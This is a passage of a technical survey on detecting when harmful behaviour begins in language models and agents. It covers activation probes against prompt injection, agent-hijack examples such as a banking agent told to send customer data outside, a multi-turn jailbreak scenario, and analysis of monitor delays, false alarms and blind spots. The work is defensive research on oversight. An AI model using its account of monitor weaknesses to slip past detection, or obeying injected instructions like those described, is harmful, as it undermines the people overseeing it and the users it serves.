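$$A_t=\sum_{i=0}^{t}u^\top(h_{i+1}-h_i)=u^\top(h_{t+1}-h_0)$$

Only the start and the end remain. In the cooking example, the running sums from step 2 onwards are 3, 3, 0, 4 and 4, which are exactly the state scores. Adding up the changes has undone the subtraction. If every run has the same system prompt, $u^\top h_0$ is a constant, and a threshold on $A_t$ is equivalent to a threshold on the state score $u^\top h_{t+1}$. DART's alarm is therefore a state probe, although it learns its direction from changes. The individual scores $r_i$ still measure change, and DART uses them to find the segment responsible. (A cumulative-sum detector avoids this equivalence by resetting its total whenever it falls below zero.)

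### Removing harmless drift

The original direction worked poorly when attacks were sparse, because the average score of harmless segments along it was not zero. In one benchmark on Qwen3-8B, that average was −12.7, so the sum tended to fall throughout a run and often peaked before the attack.

Wang and colleagues correct the direction in two stages. They first remove the component of $u$ that points along the average harmless change. They then remove the components along which harmless changes vary most, up to 16 directions in total, out of several thousand dimensions. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning these directions and $w$ is the original direction, the corrected one is

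$$u\propto(I-QQ^\top)w$$

In the cooking example, harmless changes move along the first coordinate, so the projection turns the weights $(1,1)$ into $(0,1)$. The move to chemistry then scores 0, and the onset still scores 3. But the corrected weights would help the state probe just as much, since it would also score harmless chemistry 0.

The removed directions reflected the ordinary structure of tool use. The average harmless change mostly reflected how far the run had progressed. The next directions separated tool outputs from user messages, and later ones separated one tool from another. Subtracting the previous state had not fully removed any of these patterns.

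### DART's results

Wang and colleagues tested DART on six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using two benchmarks. In MT-AgentRisk, users split a harmful task into steps that seem permissible. In ASEval, an attacker injects instructions into an otherwise benign run. An average ASEval run has 6.7 segments, of which 1.8 are bad. For each model and benchmark, they fitted the direction on 30 harmful and 30 benign runs and evaluated it on 40 of each.

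| | ASEval, original direction | ASEval, corrected | MT-AgentRisk, original | MT-AgentRisk, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per run | 0.57–0.71 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attacks caught | 7–40% | 60–85% | 100% | 100% |
| Benign runs flagged, average | 2% | 0% | 20% | 12% |

The ranges cover the six models. No false alarms in 40 benign runs is a good result, but the true false-alarm rate for any one model could still be as high as about 7%.

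On ASEval, the correction greatly improved the classification of whole runs but not of single segments. On Qwen3-8B, the AUROC for whole runs rose from 0.71 to 0.96, while the AUROC for separating injected segments from harmless ones went from 0.70 to 0.69. The correction helped by stopping harmless drift from accumulating. Removing only the average harmless change raised the AUROC for whole runs to 0.75, and removing one more direction raised it to 0.91.

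Perfect detection on MT-AgentRisk is surprising because the individual turns of its attacks seem permissible. The evaluation reports no baseline that classifies the text of the conversation, so it doesn't rule out that harmful and benign conversations differ in ways a much simpler classifier could detect.

Some alarms counted as catching an attack are false alarms, because they come before the attack starts. With the original direction, all four alarms on harmful ASEval runs with Qwen3-32B came before the first injected segment. With the corrected direction, 13–16% of alarms still did.

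The individual change scores helped find the source of the attack. On ASEval, the segment with the largest score was an injected one 78–83% of the time for five of the six models, compared with 22–30% by chance. A state score can't identify the source directly, because it stays high after the responsible segment has passed.

After an alarm, DART quotes the suspect segment to the agent and tells it not to carry out that step. This reduced the fraction of harmful MT-AgentRisk runs that ended without a refusal from 84% to 25%. ToolShield, which gives the agent fixed safety advice for each tool, reduced it only to 55%. AgentSpec, which checks each action against handwritten rules, never intervened because no single action broke a rule. On ASEval, DART reduced the fraction from 97% to 52%. But in a separate test of injections that steal data, quoting the attack raised the success rate against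 Qwen3-8B from 33% to 87%, apparently because the model obeyed the quotation.

### Comparing the state with the change

One of DART's ablations compares the two inputs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. Wang and colleagues fitted each direction on three applications and tested it on the fourth. The average AUROC over the six models was 0.884 with states and 0.925 with changes. The largest gain was on Mistral-Small-24B, from 0.765 to 0.847, while Qwen3-14B stayed at 0.96.

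This is the best direct evidence for change features, but part of the gain comes from choosing a better layer. When travel was the test application, the layer selection procedure used with states picked a misleading early layer for several models, and the AUROC dropped to between 0.55 and 0.77. With changes, it was between 0.84 and 1.00. Choosing the layer more reliably might close some of the gap for state probes. The comparison also scores individual segments, so it doesn't show that changes are better when DART adds them up.

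State probes can work very well when the relevant condition persists. *Goal-Drift Probes* tested an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B on simulated household tasks. A linear probe on the current activation predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. Position in the run could have inflated this result, but the AUROC stayed at or above 0.939 at every layer after the researchers removed all linear information about the step number.

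Measuring changes may also have an advantage only for injections, which bring foreign text into the context. Wang and colleagues tried DART's method on Agent-SafetyBench, where the agent itself decides to do something unsafe, such as sharing a confidential file. The AUROC was only 0.65–0.71 for the more capable models and near chance for the weakest. They suggest that unsafe and ordinary tool calls produce similar activations. DART's segments may also lower the AUROC, because each combines the agent's action with the input that follows. A monitor for the agent's own decisions would need to read the activations before the action runs.

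### Separating the instruction from the action

DART uses attribution to look for the change that occurs when an injected instruction enters the context. The agent's bad behavior starts with a different change, when the agent acts on that instruction, which may happen several steps later or never.

The classifier in *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) reads the finished text log of an agent's run and labels each step as benign, injection point, hijacked or failed injection. A failed injection is a step where an instruction arrives that the agent later resists. In one example, a banking agent looks up loan fees, and the result contains an instruction to send customer data to an outside address for "verification". That step is labeled the injection point. The next step, where the agent adds the address as a beneficiary, is labeled hijacked.

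DriftNet converts each step's text into a vector with an existing sentence encoder and adds four features, such as whether the agent's action involves an outside email address. It does not compute differences between steps, but a small transformer reads the whole sequence in both directions and can learn which earlier or later steps to compare with the current one.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained and tested it on synthetic runs of 3 to 11 steps. The test set had 775 successful attacks and shared no task templates with the training set. The table gives the share of attacks whose injection point was predicted exactly, and the overlap between predicted and true hijacked steps (the number of steps in both sets divided by the number in either).

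| How the agent complied | Attacks | Exact injection point | Overlap of hijacked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the attacker to the end | 450 | 99.8% | 0.998 |
| Complied for one or two steps, then recovered | 208 | 98.6% | 0.964 |
| Continued its task, then complied later | 117 | 94.9% | 0.936 |
| All attacks | 775 | 98.7% | 0.979 |

Delayed attacks were the hardest to locate and made up eight of the 12 that DriftNet missed altogether. A simple keyword-and-count baseline caught 90% of the attacks in the first row, but only 11% and 17% in the next two. The baseline lacks both the sentence encoder and the sequence model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from relating steps to each other.

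The results may not carry over to real agents, because one language model wrote all the runs. Also, a lookup based only on the fictional people and companies in a run could separate successful attacks from other runs with 87% accuracy. These clues can't explain how DriftNet located individual steps, but they may have inflated the results for whole runs.

A live version would also have to classify injections with less information. DriftNet correctly labeled all 218 failed injections in the test set, but it could read the steps that followed. When a malicious instruction first arrives, a live classifier can only estimate whether the agent will obey it. The classifier could warn the operator at that step and wait for the agent's next action before labeling the run hijacked.

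### Harmless changes

The main objection to change features is that harmless events also produce large changes. In early work, Abdelnabi and colleagues asked Mixtral 8x7B to summarize harmless chat logs, which naturally contain many instructions. The average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for ordinary clean documents and 1.57 for attacks. Adding an emphatic warning to ignore instructions in the log lowered the average to 0.54, which they took as evidence that the method responds to instructions the model is likely to follow. Without the warning, a threshold low enough to catch weaker attacks would also flag many harmless logs.

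A trivial measure of change can look like an excellent detector if every attack adds text. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested a computer-use agent on web pages with and without injected text. A classifier separated the two conditions perfectly using only the step number, the length of the run, the prompt length and the difference in prompt length from the clean version. A deployed monitor wouldn't have the clean version for comparison, but the result shows that a detector can score well on such a test by noticing that text was inserted, regardless of its content.

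Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, measured the problem for state probes on AgentDojo. They compared each attack with the same conversation without the injection, and with a version that replaced the malicious request with a harmless notice in the same formatting. Probes trained in the usual way flagged most conversations of both harmless kinds. They then added conversations like these to the training data as negatives. Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on DART's direction with Qwen3-8B.

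| Detector | Harmless case | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| State probe, usual training | Same conversation without the injection | 80% |
| State probe, usual training | Harmless notice formatted like an injection | 98% |
| State probe, matched negatives | Same conversation without the injection | 17% |
| State probe, matched negatives | Harmless notice formatted like an injection | 11% |
| DART's direction, single segment | Long harmless story | 0% |
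| DART's direction, single segment | Harmless command formatted like an injection | 98% |
| DriftNet, whole run | Legitimate content that resembles an attack | 2.9% |
| DriftNet, whole run | Injection that the agent resisted | 0% |

The state-probe figures are medians over six models, in applications included in the probes' training data. The detectors' data differed, so small differences between their figures mean little. DART's direction reacted to harmless commands in the attack's formatting as often as the ordinary state probe did. Subtraction can't remove this reaction, because the suspicious formatting is part of what has just changed. DART's direction did not react to the long story, so it measures more than length.

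Matched negatives reduced these false alarms without any change features. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, Kale and Vishwanath's probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications outside its training data, it raised few false alarms but missed more attacks. At the default threshold, it flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the ordinary probe. Neither paper trains a change probe on matched negatives, so it is unknown whether the two methods would work better together.

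These tests also use short runs and leave out most everyday changes of topic and tone. A threshold set on short runs is too low for long ones, as with maximum pooling over long prompts, so the developer would need to set it on benign runs as long and varied as those in actual use.

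## Measuring whether and how soon the change is caught

Developers usually sum up a token-level classifier with one AUROC over all tokens. This pools onsets with continuation tokens, and the result is a weighted average. If a share $\pi$ of the bad tokens are onsets, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\pi\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{onset}}+(1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{continuation}}$$

Suppose one bad token in eleven is an onset, about the ratio in Itkin's hallucination data, and compare two invented detectors.

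| | Onsets | Continuation | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Detector B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Detector A looks excellent, although it can't distinguish an onset from ordinary text. Detector B has roughly the profile that Snel and Oh found for entropy, and it looks useless.

Which detector is better depends on how much harm a delay of one token does. Suppose the scores of each kind of token follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold is set to flag 1% of acceptable tokens. A then flags only 1% of onsets but 83% of the tokens that follow, so it usually raises the alarm one token late. B flags 13% of onsets and almost nothing afterwards. For a chatbot filter, A is far better, because a delay of one token does almost no harm. But if each step is an agent's action, A usually raises the alarm just after the agent has taken a harmful action, such as deleting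 a database. The pooled figure can't show which detector to use, because it doesn't take into account the threshold or when the alarm is raised.

Scores for whole responses hide timing even more. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied language models that get stuck repeating themselves until they reach the length limit. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models and located the first token of each loop. One of their detectors was a deliberately useless rule that flags the last token of any response that hits the limit. On the model Apertus-8B, this rule had a per-response AUROC of 0.9990, nearly the same as a linear probe's 0.9994. The rule had an unusual advantage, because the study counted only loops that ran to the limit. But the rule's median alarm came 3,276 tokens after the loop began, while the probe's came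 172 tokens before.

Hospitals have had the same problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, which is meant to warn of sepsis early. In an evaluation cited by De Negri and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 on those made before clinicians had ordered a first test or treatment. Its predictions seem to have depended partly on clinicians already suspecting sepsis.

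### Recall, delay and false alarms

Let $\theta$ be the onset, $\tau$ the step of the first alarm and $T$ the last step of the transcript. Four quantities describe how a live detector performs:

- **Onset recall** is the share of transcripts with an onset in which the first alarm comes at or after it, so that $\theta\le\tau\le T$. A developer can also set a limit on how late the alarm may come.
- **Detection delay** is $\tau-\theta$, averaged over the onsets the detector catches.
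- **Delay with misses counted** is the average over all transcripts with an onset, where each miss counts as $T-\theta$, the longest possible delay.
- **Mean time to a false alarm** is the average number of steps before an alarm when the behavior stays acceptable throughout. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate per step.

The second figure is easy to misread without the third. Suppose five transcripts each continue for 100 steps after the onset. One detector catches one onset after 2 steps and misses the other four, so its detection delay is 2 steps. Another catches all five after 20 steps. If each miss counts as 100 steps, the first detector's average delay is 80.4 steps and the second's is still 20.

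*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) defines "delay" differently, as the fraction of the text the monitor reads before a correct alarm. An alarm halfway through a 100-step solution has a delay of 0.5 whether the mistake was at step 10 or step 49. By this measure, a single fixed threshold raised alarms earlier than more elaborate sequential tests. But each text had only one overall label, so some of those early alarms may have come before anything had gone wrong.

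An alarm before the onset could be a real forecast or a lucky false alarm, and evaluations treat it differently. Itkin counts it as a miss. Qwen3Guard's developers report it separately, and *Predict, Don't React* counts any alarm up to the end of the first unsafe sentence as timely. De Negri and colleagues give credit for early alarms but compare them with alarms raised at random. Without this comparison, a detector could get credit for forecasting just by raising many alarms. When random alarms caught a failing Apertus response, they came before the loop about 25% of the time, compared with 66% for the probe.

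The unit of the false-alarm rate matters just as much. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of acceptable tokens and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in a clean response of 120 tokens is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{120}\approx 0.70$$

To keep false alarms to 1% of such responses, the detector could flag only about one acceptable token in 12,000. In practice, errors tend to cluster because neighboring tokens share most of their context, so more responses have no false alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that without independence, a false-alarm rate of $p$ at each of $n$ opportunities can produce an overall rate anywhere from $p$ to the smaller of $np$ and 1. Developers therefore have to measure the per-response rate, because they can't calculate it from the per-token rate.

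For an agent, false alarms may be better counted over a larger unit than one response. If a system makes ten attempts at each task and each attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of tasks will have at least one, again assuming independence. Gao tested activation monitors on the AgentDojo benchmark, using ten recorded attempts at each task and counting a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered the monitor. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts, but with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate per task, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent carried out an injected instruction. Two other monitors, with thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate, had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data.

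### The cumulative-sum rule and Lorden's bound

A detector that uses only the latest score discards the evidence in earlier scores. Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that studies how to use that evidence. In the simplest version of the problem, observations follow one distribution, $p_0$, until an unknown time and another, $p_1$, from then on. The goal is to raise an alarm soon after the change while limiting false alarms before it.

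The best-known method is the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It starts with $S_0=0$ and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the log-likelihood ratio of the new observation, $\ell_t=\log\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}$.
2. Add it to the running total, and set the total to zero if it has become negative.
3. Raise an alarm if the total has reached the threshold $h$.

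The running total after step $t$ is therefore

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ell_t)$$

Here is an invented example with $h=2.5$ and an onset at token 5.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood ratio | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| $S_t$ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The alarm comes at token 8, three tokens after the onset. The harmless token 2 scores almost as high as the bad ones, but the bad ones come close together. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that the log-likelihood ratio is negative on average before the change and positive after it, so the total stays near zero and then climbs. The reset keeps a long run of acceptable tokens from hiding a change. Without it, 100 acceptable tokens at −0.5 each would leave the total at −50, and it would take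 dozens of bad tokens to bring the total back to zero.

The resets also give an estimate of the onset, which is the step after the total was last zero. In the example this is token 5, which is correct. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, use this rule to find where an attack string begins in a user's prompt. They don't know $p_1$, so they replace the log-likelihood ratio with the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, measured against its usual level in the system prompt. On Llama-2-7B, 79.6% of their alarms fell inside the attack string, compared with 17–46% for detectors that measure how improbable the text is within a short window. In their main setting, though, entropy at its usual level doesn't change the total, so nothing steadily lowers it on clean text, and a long harmless prompt has more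 chances to reach the threshold.

Setting $h=\ln\gamma$ keeps the mean time to a false alarm at $\gamma$ steps or more. The statistician Gary Lorden, whose early work on the subject grew partly out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) in *Beyond boundaries*, proved in 1971 that no rule meeting this requirement can have an expected delay much below

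$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{D},\qquad D=\mathbb E_{1}\left[\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\right]$$

where $\mathbb E_1$ is the average over observations after the change. $D$ is the KL divergence, so each bad step supplies $D$ nats of evidence on average, and the detector needs about $\ln\gamma$ nats before it can raise the alarm. The bound concerns the worst case over all onset positions and all preceding observations. It becomes exact only as false alarms become very rare, and in that limit the cumulative-sum rule attains it. A tenfold reduction in false alarms adds only $2.3/D$ steps to the bound.

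This version of the theory treats observations as independent, which tokens are not. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking instead for a change in the distribution of each observation given the past. The theory also assumes that bad steps are all equally informative on average, whereas the case for onset labels depends on the onset being more informative than later steps. In the earlier example of a model that breaks a rule, the onset supplied 4.6 nats of evidence and each continuation step only 0.054. When the evidence is this concentrated, a detector that doesn't raise the alarm at the onset waits a long time. With $\gamma=100$, the threshold is 4.6 and the alarm comes at the onset, but with $\gamma=1{,}000$, the threshold is 6.9 and the alarm comes 43 steps later.

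Xie and colleagues also describe an older method, the Shewhart chart, which compares only the latest log-likelihood ratio with a threshold. For a given false-alarm rate, it gives the best chance of catching a change at the step where it occurs. It therefore suits a detector trained on onset labels, while cumulative sums work better when evidence continues to arrive after the change.

### Itkin's detectors on hallucination onsets

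Itkin applied this theory to false passages in RAGTruth. The test set had 2,700 responses, 943 of which contained at least one false passage. All the detectors used the same 33 features per token and read only forwards. The learned ones were trained on state labels, so the experiment measures onset detection but doesn't test training on onsets. Itkin set every threshold to give an average of one false alarm per 100 clean tokens. Under a simple model of the features, the divergence between false and true tokens was 3.5 nats, which makes Lorden's bound ln(100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens.

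| Detector | Delay for caught onsets (tokens) | Onset recall |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one token at a time | 30.8 | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a plain threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with a cumulative sum | 11.5 | 24% |

A textbook cumulative sum, which assumed the features were independent and normally distributed, took about 41 tokens to catch the change. The features don't fit this model, so the scores it added up were wrong.

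The recurrent network with a cumulative sum caught the change 19.3 tokens sooner than logistic regression. About two thirds of that gain, 12.9 tokens, came from judging individual tokens better by replacing the linear score with the decision trees' score. Accumulating the trees' scores saved another 4.5 tokens. The recurrent network's use of context accounted for the last 1.9, which is within the noise.

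The fastest detector also had the lowest recall. The table averages each detector's delay over only the onsets it caught, so the averages cover different sets of onsets. With misses counted, the delays were between 56 and 66 tokens, and the large differences in speed mostly disappeared.

An alarm before the onset counts as a miss, so recall can be low even when the detector reacts to false passages. When Itkin made the fastest detector's threshold stricter, from one false alarm per 50 clean tokens to one per 200, its recall rose from 19% to 32%. A stricter threshold can increase recall only if the looser one had often triggered the alarm too soon.

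One false alarm per 100 tokens is also far too many for a filter that stops the response. A typical RAGTruth response has about 120 tokens, so such a filter would interrupt most clean ones. Limiting false alarms to 1% of clean responses would raise the threshold from 4.6 to about 9.4 nats. The lower bound on detection delay would rise only to 2.7 tokens, but that bound assumes 3.5 nats of evidence per token, and the recurrent network's score supplied just 0.78. At that rate, reaching the threshold takes about 12 tokens. The average false passage lasts only 11, so many would end before the detector had enough evidence.

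The gap between 0.78 and 3.5 nats explains much of the distance from the bound. It would account for a delay of 5.9 tokens at the original threshold, about half the 11.5 that Itkin observed. Rescaling the scores can't close the gap, because the threshold then has to change by the same factor. Itkin also tried adding information by generating five more answers to each prompt and measuring how strongly they contradicted each sentence. This added an estimated 0.83 nats of divergence, but the delay stayed the same. One reason may be that a detector that adds up one score per token relies mainly on differences in average feature values, while false tokens differ from true ones more in how widely their features vary. The difference in averages contributes only 0.40 nats in the raw features.

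The 1.3-token bound is a rough estimate. Some features summarize several neighboring tokens, so consecutive observations share information and the true bound is probably higher. A different estimate of the divergence, 2.8 nats, gave a bound of 1.6 tokens. All the figures come from one corpus, and the analysis covers only the first false passage in each response. The ranking of the detectors may carry over to harmful text or agent actions, but there is little reason to expect the same delays.

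### Credit for a late hit

Researchers who detect faults in machines and computer networks also deal with long abnormal episodes. For years, many of them scored detectors by a rule called point adjustment, which counts every point in an abnormal episode as detected if the detector flags any of them.

Suppose a test set has 100,000 tokens, including 20 harmful passages of 300 tokens each, and a detector flags 1% of tokens at random. It flags about 60 of the 6,000 harmful tokens and 940 of the harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.02. But it has a 95% chance of flagging at least one token in each harmful passage. Point adjustment therefore counts about 5,700 harmful tokens as detected, while the number of false alarms stays at 940. This raises the detector's F1 to 0.90, and longer passages would raise it further.

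*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed that random scores could match the best published methods under this rule. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes two ways of limiting the credit. The first counts an episode as detected only if the detector flags one of its first $k$ points. With $k=10$, the random detector catches 10% of the passages in the example, and its F1 falls to 0.15. The second gives credit only for the points after the first hit, so an earlier alarm gets more credit.

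The replacements also have weaknesses. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested them by giving random detectors several attempts and keeping the best score. On 250 series with one anomaly each, Lyu counted how often that score reached at least 90% of the best real detector's.

| Type of score | One random attempt | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which gives credit for flags near the anomaly | 11% | 98% |
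| Scores based on the ROC curve, such as AUROC | 4–5% | 60–64% |
| Scores based on precision and recall | 1–2% | 6–8% |

All three types were fairly safe with a single attempt, but only the last stayed safe when Lyu reported the best of many. When anomalies are rare, AUROC averages over few positive points, so it varies widely between random attempts. Precision stays low because nearly everything a random detector flags is normal. A developer who trains a probe on each of 40 layers and reports the best test AUROC also risks reporting a score that is high by chance.

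Safety evaluations often count an attack as stopped no matter where in the response the classifier flags it. This is reasonable if the system withholds the response until the classifier has read all of it. If the system shows text as it is written, a flag at the last sentence of a harmful recipe should count as a miss.

### A reporting standard

A useful report gives the share of onsets flagged at the first bad step, within 5 steps, within 20 steps and at any point afterwards, all at the same false-alarm rate. Each episode should count once, or the longest ones will dominate the results. These figures would have shown the difference between detectors A and B, and readers can use them to apply their own limit on delay. The operator of a chatbot may accept a delay of 20 tokens, while someone running an agent with access to a database needs the alarm before the next action.

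All tokens of a transcript have to be on the same side of the train/test split. Neighboring tokens share a topic, a history and usually a label, so a classifier trained on tokens 1 to 50 and 52 to 100 can guess the label of token 51 by recognizing the transcript. Transcripts that share a prompt or an opening have to stay together too, including the matched pairs that differ only in their next step. De Negri and colleagues kept all ten responses to a prompt in the same split for this reason. They chose thresholds on a third set of prompts, aiming for 5% false alarms, and got 4.5% to 5.6% on test prompts from the same sources. On new sources, false alarms fell below 1%, but some probes also became less useful. The share of the basic Llama probe's alarms that came before the loop, for example, dropped from 59% to 20%. A test on unfamiliar material should therefore report both false alarms and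 timing.

Onset labels are uncertain, so an alarm slightly before the marked step may be correct. When human reviewers checked the onsets a language model had marked in the loop study, they kept 74% to 92% of them, depending on which model wrote the responses. For two of the three models, 97% of the marks were within 64 tokens of the reviewer's, but for Apertus, 13 of 139 were off by at least 256 tokens. A tolerance window allows for such errors by counting any alarm within a set distance of the label as a hit, and its width should match the disagreement between annotators. However, random alarms can also count as hits. A detector that raises one random alarm per 100 tokens has a 47% chance of scoring a hit in a 64-token window. The report should therefore give scores at several widths, with a random detector's score for each.

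Test sets usually contain far more bad behavior than real use does. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bad transcripts and flags 1% of clean ones. If half the transcripts are bad, 99% of its alarms are correct, but if one in a thousand is bad, only 8% are. Recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on this proportion, so an evaluation should also state how many false alarms to expect for each real one at a realistic rate of bad behavior. Establishing a low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of clean data. Gao calculates that it takes at least 59 independent clean cases to set a threshold that keeps false alarms below 5% with 95% confidence. By the same formula, a limit of 1% takes 299.

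The clean data also need to include the rare healthy responses that resemble the failure, because a detector could pass a test made up mostly of uneventful text and still raise false alarms on them. In the loop study, most of the labels that reviewers overturned were on responses that repeated themselves for a good reason, such as checking one number after another. The study counted such responses as healthy but didn't measure the probes' false alarms on them separately.

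| Test transcripts | What to report |
|---|---|
| Bad behavior starts | Recall by position, and delay with misses counted |
| Nothing unusual happens | False alarms per 1,000 transcripts |
| The topic, tone or tool changes harmlessly | False alarms per 1,000 changes |
| The agent repairs and discloses its mistake | Steps until the alarm ends |
| Bad behavior starts again after a repair | Recall and delay for the second start |

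The last two rows matter for monitors that keep running after an alarm, and cumulative sums can do badly on both. If the total rises by 1 nat per step during 50 bad steps and falls by 0.5 per acceptable step, it takes 100 acceptable steps to return to zero. During that time, the monitor would keep flagging an agent that had already repaired its mistake, and would not raise a new alarm if the agent misbehaved again. Resetting the total after each alarm avoids this, but the monitor then needs a separate record of whether anyone has undone the damage.

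## Jailbreaks within a response and across a conversation

Suppose a user discusses a crime novel with a chatbot for several turns and then asks how the burglar would open a particular model of safe. The chatbot agrees to help with the chapter, describes the dark room, and in its third sentence gives an instruction that would work on a real safe. This jailbreak has three onsets. The request onset is the user's last message, the compliance onset is the chatbot's first words, and the content onset is its third sentence.

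A conversation may contain only some of these onsets. If the chatbot refuses, the conversation has only a request onset. If it agrees to help but writes nothing that would open a safe, it has complied without producing harmful content. The chatbot can also produce harmful content by answering an innocent question carelessly.

The live classifier in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has separate output layers for requests and responses. The request layer scores the request once, at its last token, while the response layer scores every token of the response. Only the request layer has a "jailbreak" category, because the harm in a response depends on its content and not on how the user obtained it.

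### Harmful requests that get safe answers

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how often harmful requests lead to harmful responses. They sent 6,000 requests from four public datasets to seven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and a language model judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent. The datasets labeled 53% of the requests malicious, but at least 93% of the responses to those requests were safe. Request and response labels agreed on only 50.46% of the pairs, barely more than chance. Part of the gap comes from two datasets whose labels mark attempts at prompt injection, which need not ask for anything dangerous.

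The outcome also depended heavily on the model. Of the 6,000 requests, 509 got a harmful response from at least one model, but all seven models responded harmfully to only 18 of those (3.5%). For 159 requests, exactly one model gave a harmful response. A classifier that reads only the request therefore can't predict whether a particular model will comply.

Mishra and colleagues tested this with several existing classifiers, including WildGuard and Llama Guard, two open models built for safety classification. They tested each one as released and after retraining it on their response labels. The table shows the results for WildGuard as released and Llama Guard after retraining. Precision is the share of flagged pairs in which the response was harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses flagged.

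| Classifier | Text it reads | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, as released | Request | 6% | 84% |
| WildGuard, as released | Request and response | 50% | 74% |
| Llama Guard, retrained | Request | 7% | 85% |
| Llama Guard, retrained | Request and response | 75% | 88% |

When WildGuard read only the request, 94% of its flags fell on exchanges with safe responses, and it missed 16% of the harmful responses. Such a classifier may be good at finding the request onset, but it does not reliably show whether the model complied.

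### How much of the response a classifier needs

The same study tested how early in a response the retrained classifiers could predict its label. The researchers trained them on full responses, then ran them on only the first 10%, 20% and so on. They measured performance by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score about 0.036, the share of responses that were harmful. With the first 30% of a response, the five classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full-response AUPRC.

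Llama Guard's AUPRC rose the most, from 0.05 with the request alone to about 0.78 with 30% of the response and 0.885 with all of it. The other four reached 55–72% of their full-response AUPRC with the request alone, so the headline figure overstates how much the first third of the response added for them. Most of their gain came in the first 10% of the response.

The early gain probably reflects the compliance onset, because the opening words usually reveal whether a model is refusing, even if nothing dangerous has appeared yet. The study has no labels for the content onset, so it can't show whether the classifiers detected harm or predicted it. Mishra and colleagues also didn't run a monitor that stops responses, and a live monitor couldn't locate the 30% mark because the final length of an unfinished response is unknown. An attacker could also try to delay the harmful part.

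Qwen3Guard's test on ordinary responses more directly measures detection of where the harmful content starts. The first flag fell in the sentence humans had marked 86.0% of the time. To avoid stray alarms, the developers count a flag only if the classifier also flagged the previous token, which delays detection by one token.

A one-sentence delay in detection does little harm if the user hasn't seen the text yet. Qwen3Guard's developers combined the classifier with CARE, which holds back 40 tokens of output. After an alarm, CARE returns to an earlier point and lets the model try again, up to five times. On a set made up mostly of harmful requests, the share of safe responses from the small model Qwen3-4B rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The retries added an average wait of 70 tokens.

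### Predicting harm from the first token

If the opening words reveal compliance, the model's activations might reveal it just as early. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from the hidden states right after the first generated token whether the complete response would be harmful. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B answer requests from five safety benchmarks. Three other language models then judged each complete response, and the researchers kept only the responses on which all three agreed.

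ForeSight trains a linear classifier at each layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and keeps the activations that matter most to that classifier. It averages activations that rise and fall together across the training examples, then passes the averages from all layers to a small neural network. In one test, this reduced each response to 648 numbers.

For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy ranged from 65% to 88% over the five benchmarks. On HarmEval it was 79%, compared with about 63% for always guessing "safe". But on CatQA it was 65%, compared with about 63% for always guessing "harmful".

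The results for Qwen3-8B look better but rest on very few harmful responses. On HarmEval, only nine of its responses were unanimously judged harmful, and these were split among training, validation and testing. The reported scores imply that the test set contained just one. ForeSight detected it and raised one false alarm, which gives the reported F1 of 83 when averaged over the harmful and safe classes.

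It is also unclear whether the detector detects the model's decision to comply or only the danger in the request. The false alarms Wang and colleagues describe were safe or evasive answers to risky requests, and a classifier that looked only at the request would make the same error. The detector was less accurate on the hidden state just before the first token, and they concluded that the first token adds information. But they had trained it only on states after the first token, so that mismatch could also explain the drop. The detector also missed some harmful responses that followed jailbreak prompts and some that surrounded the harmful content with warnings.

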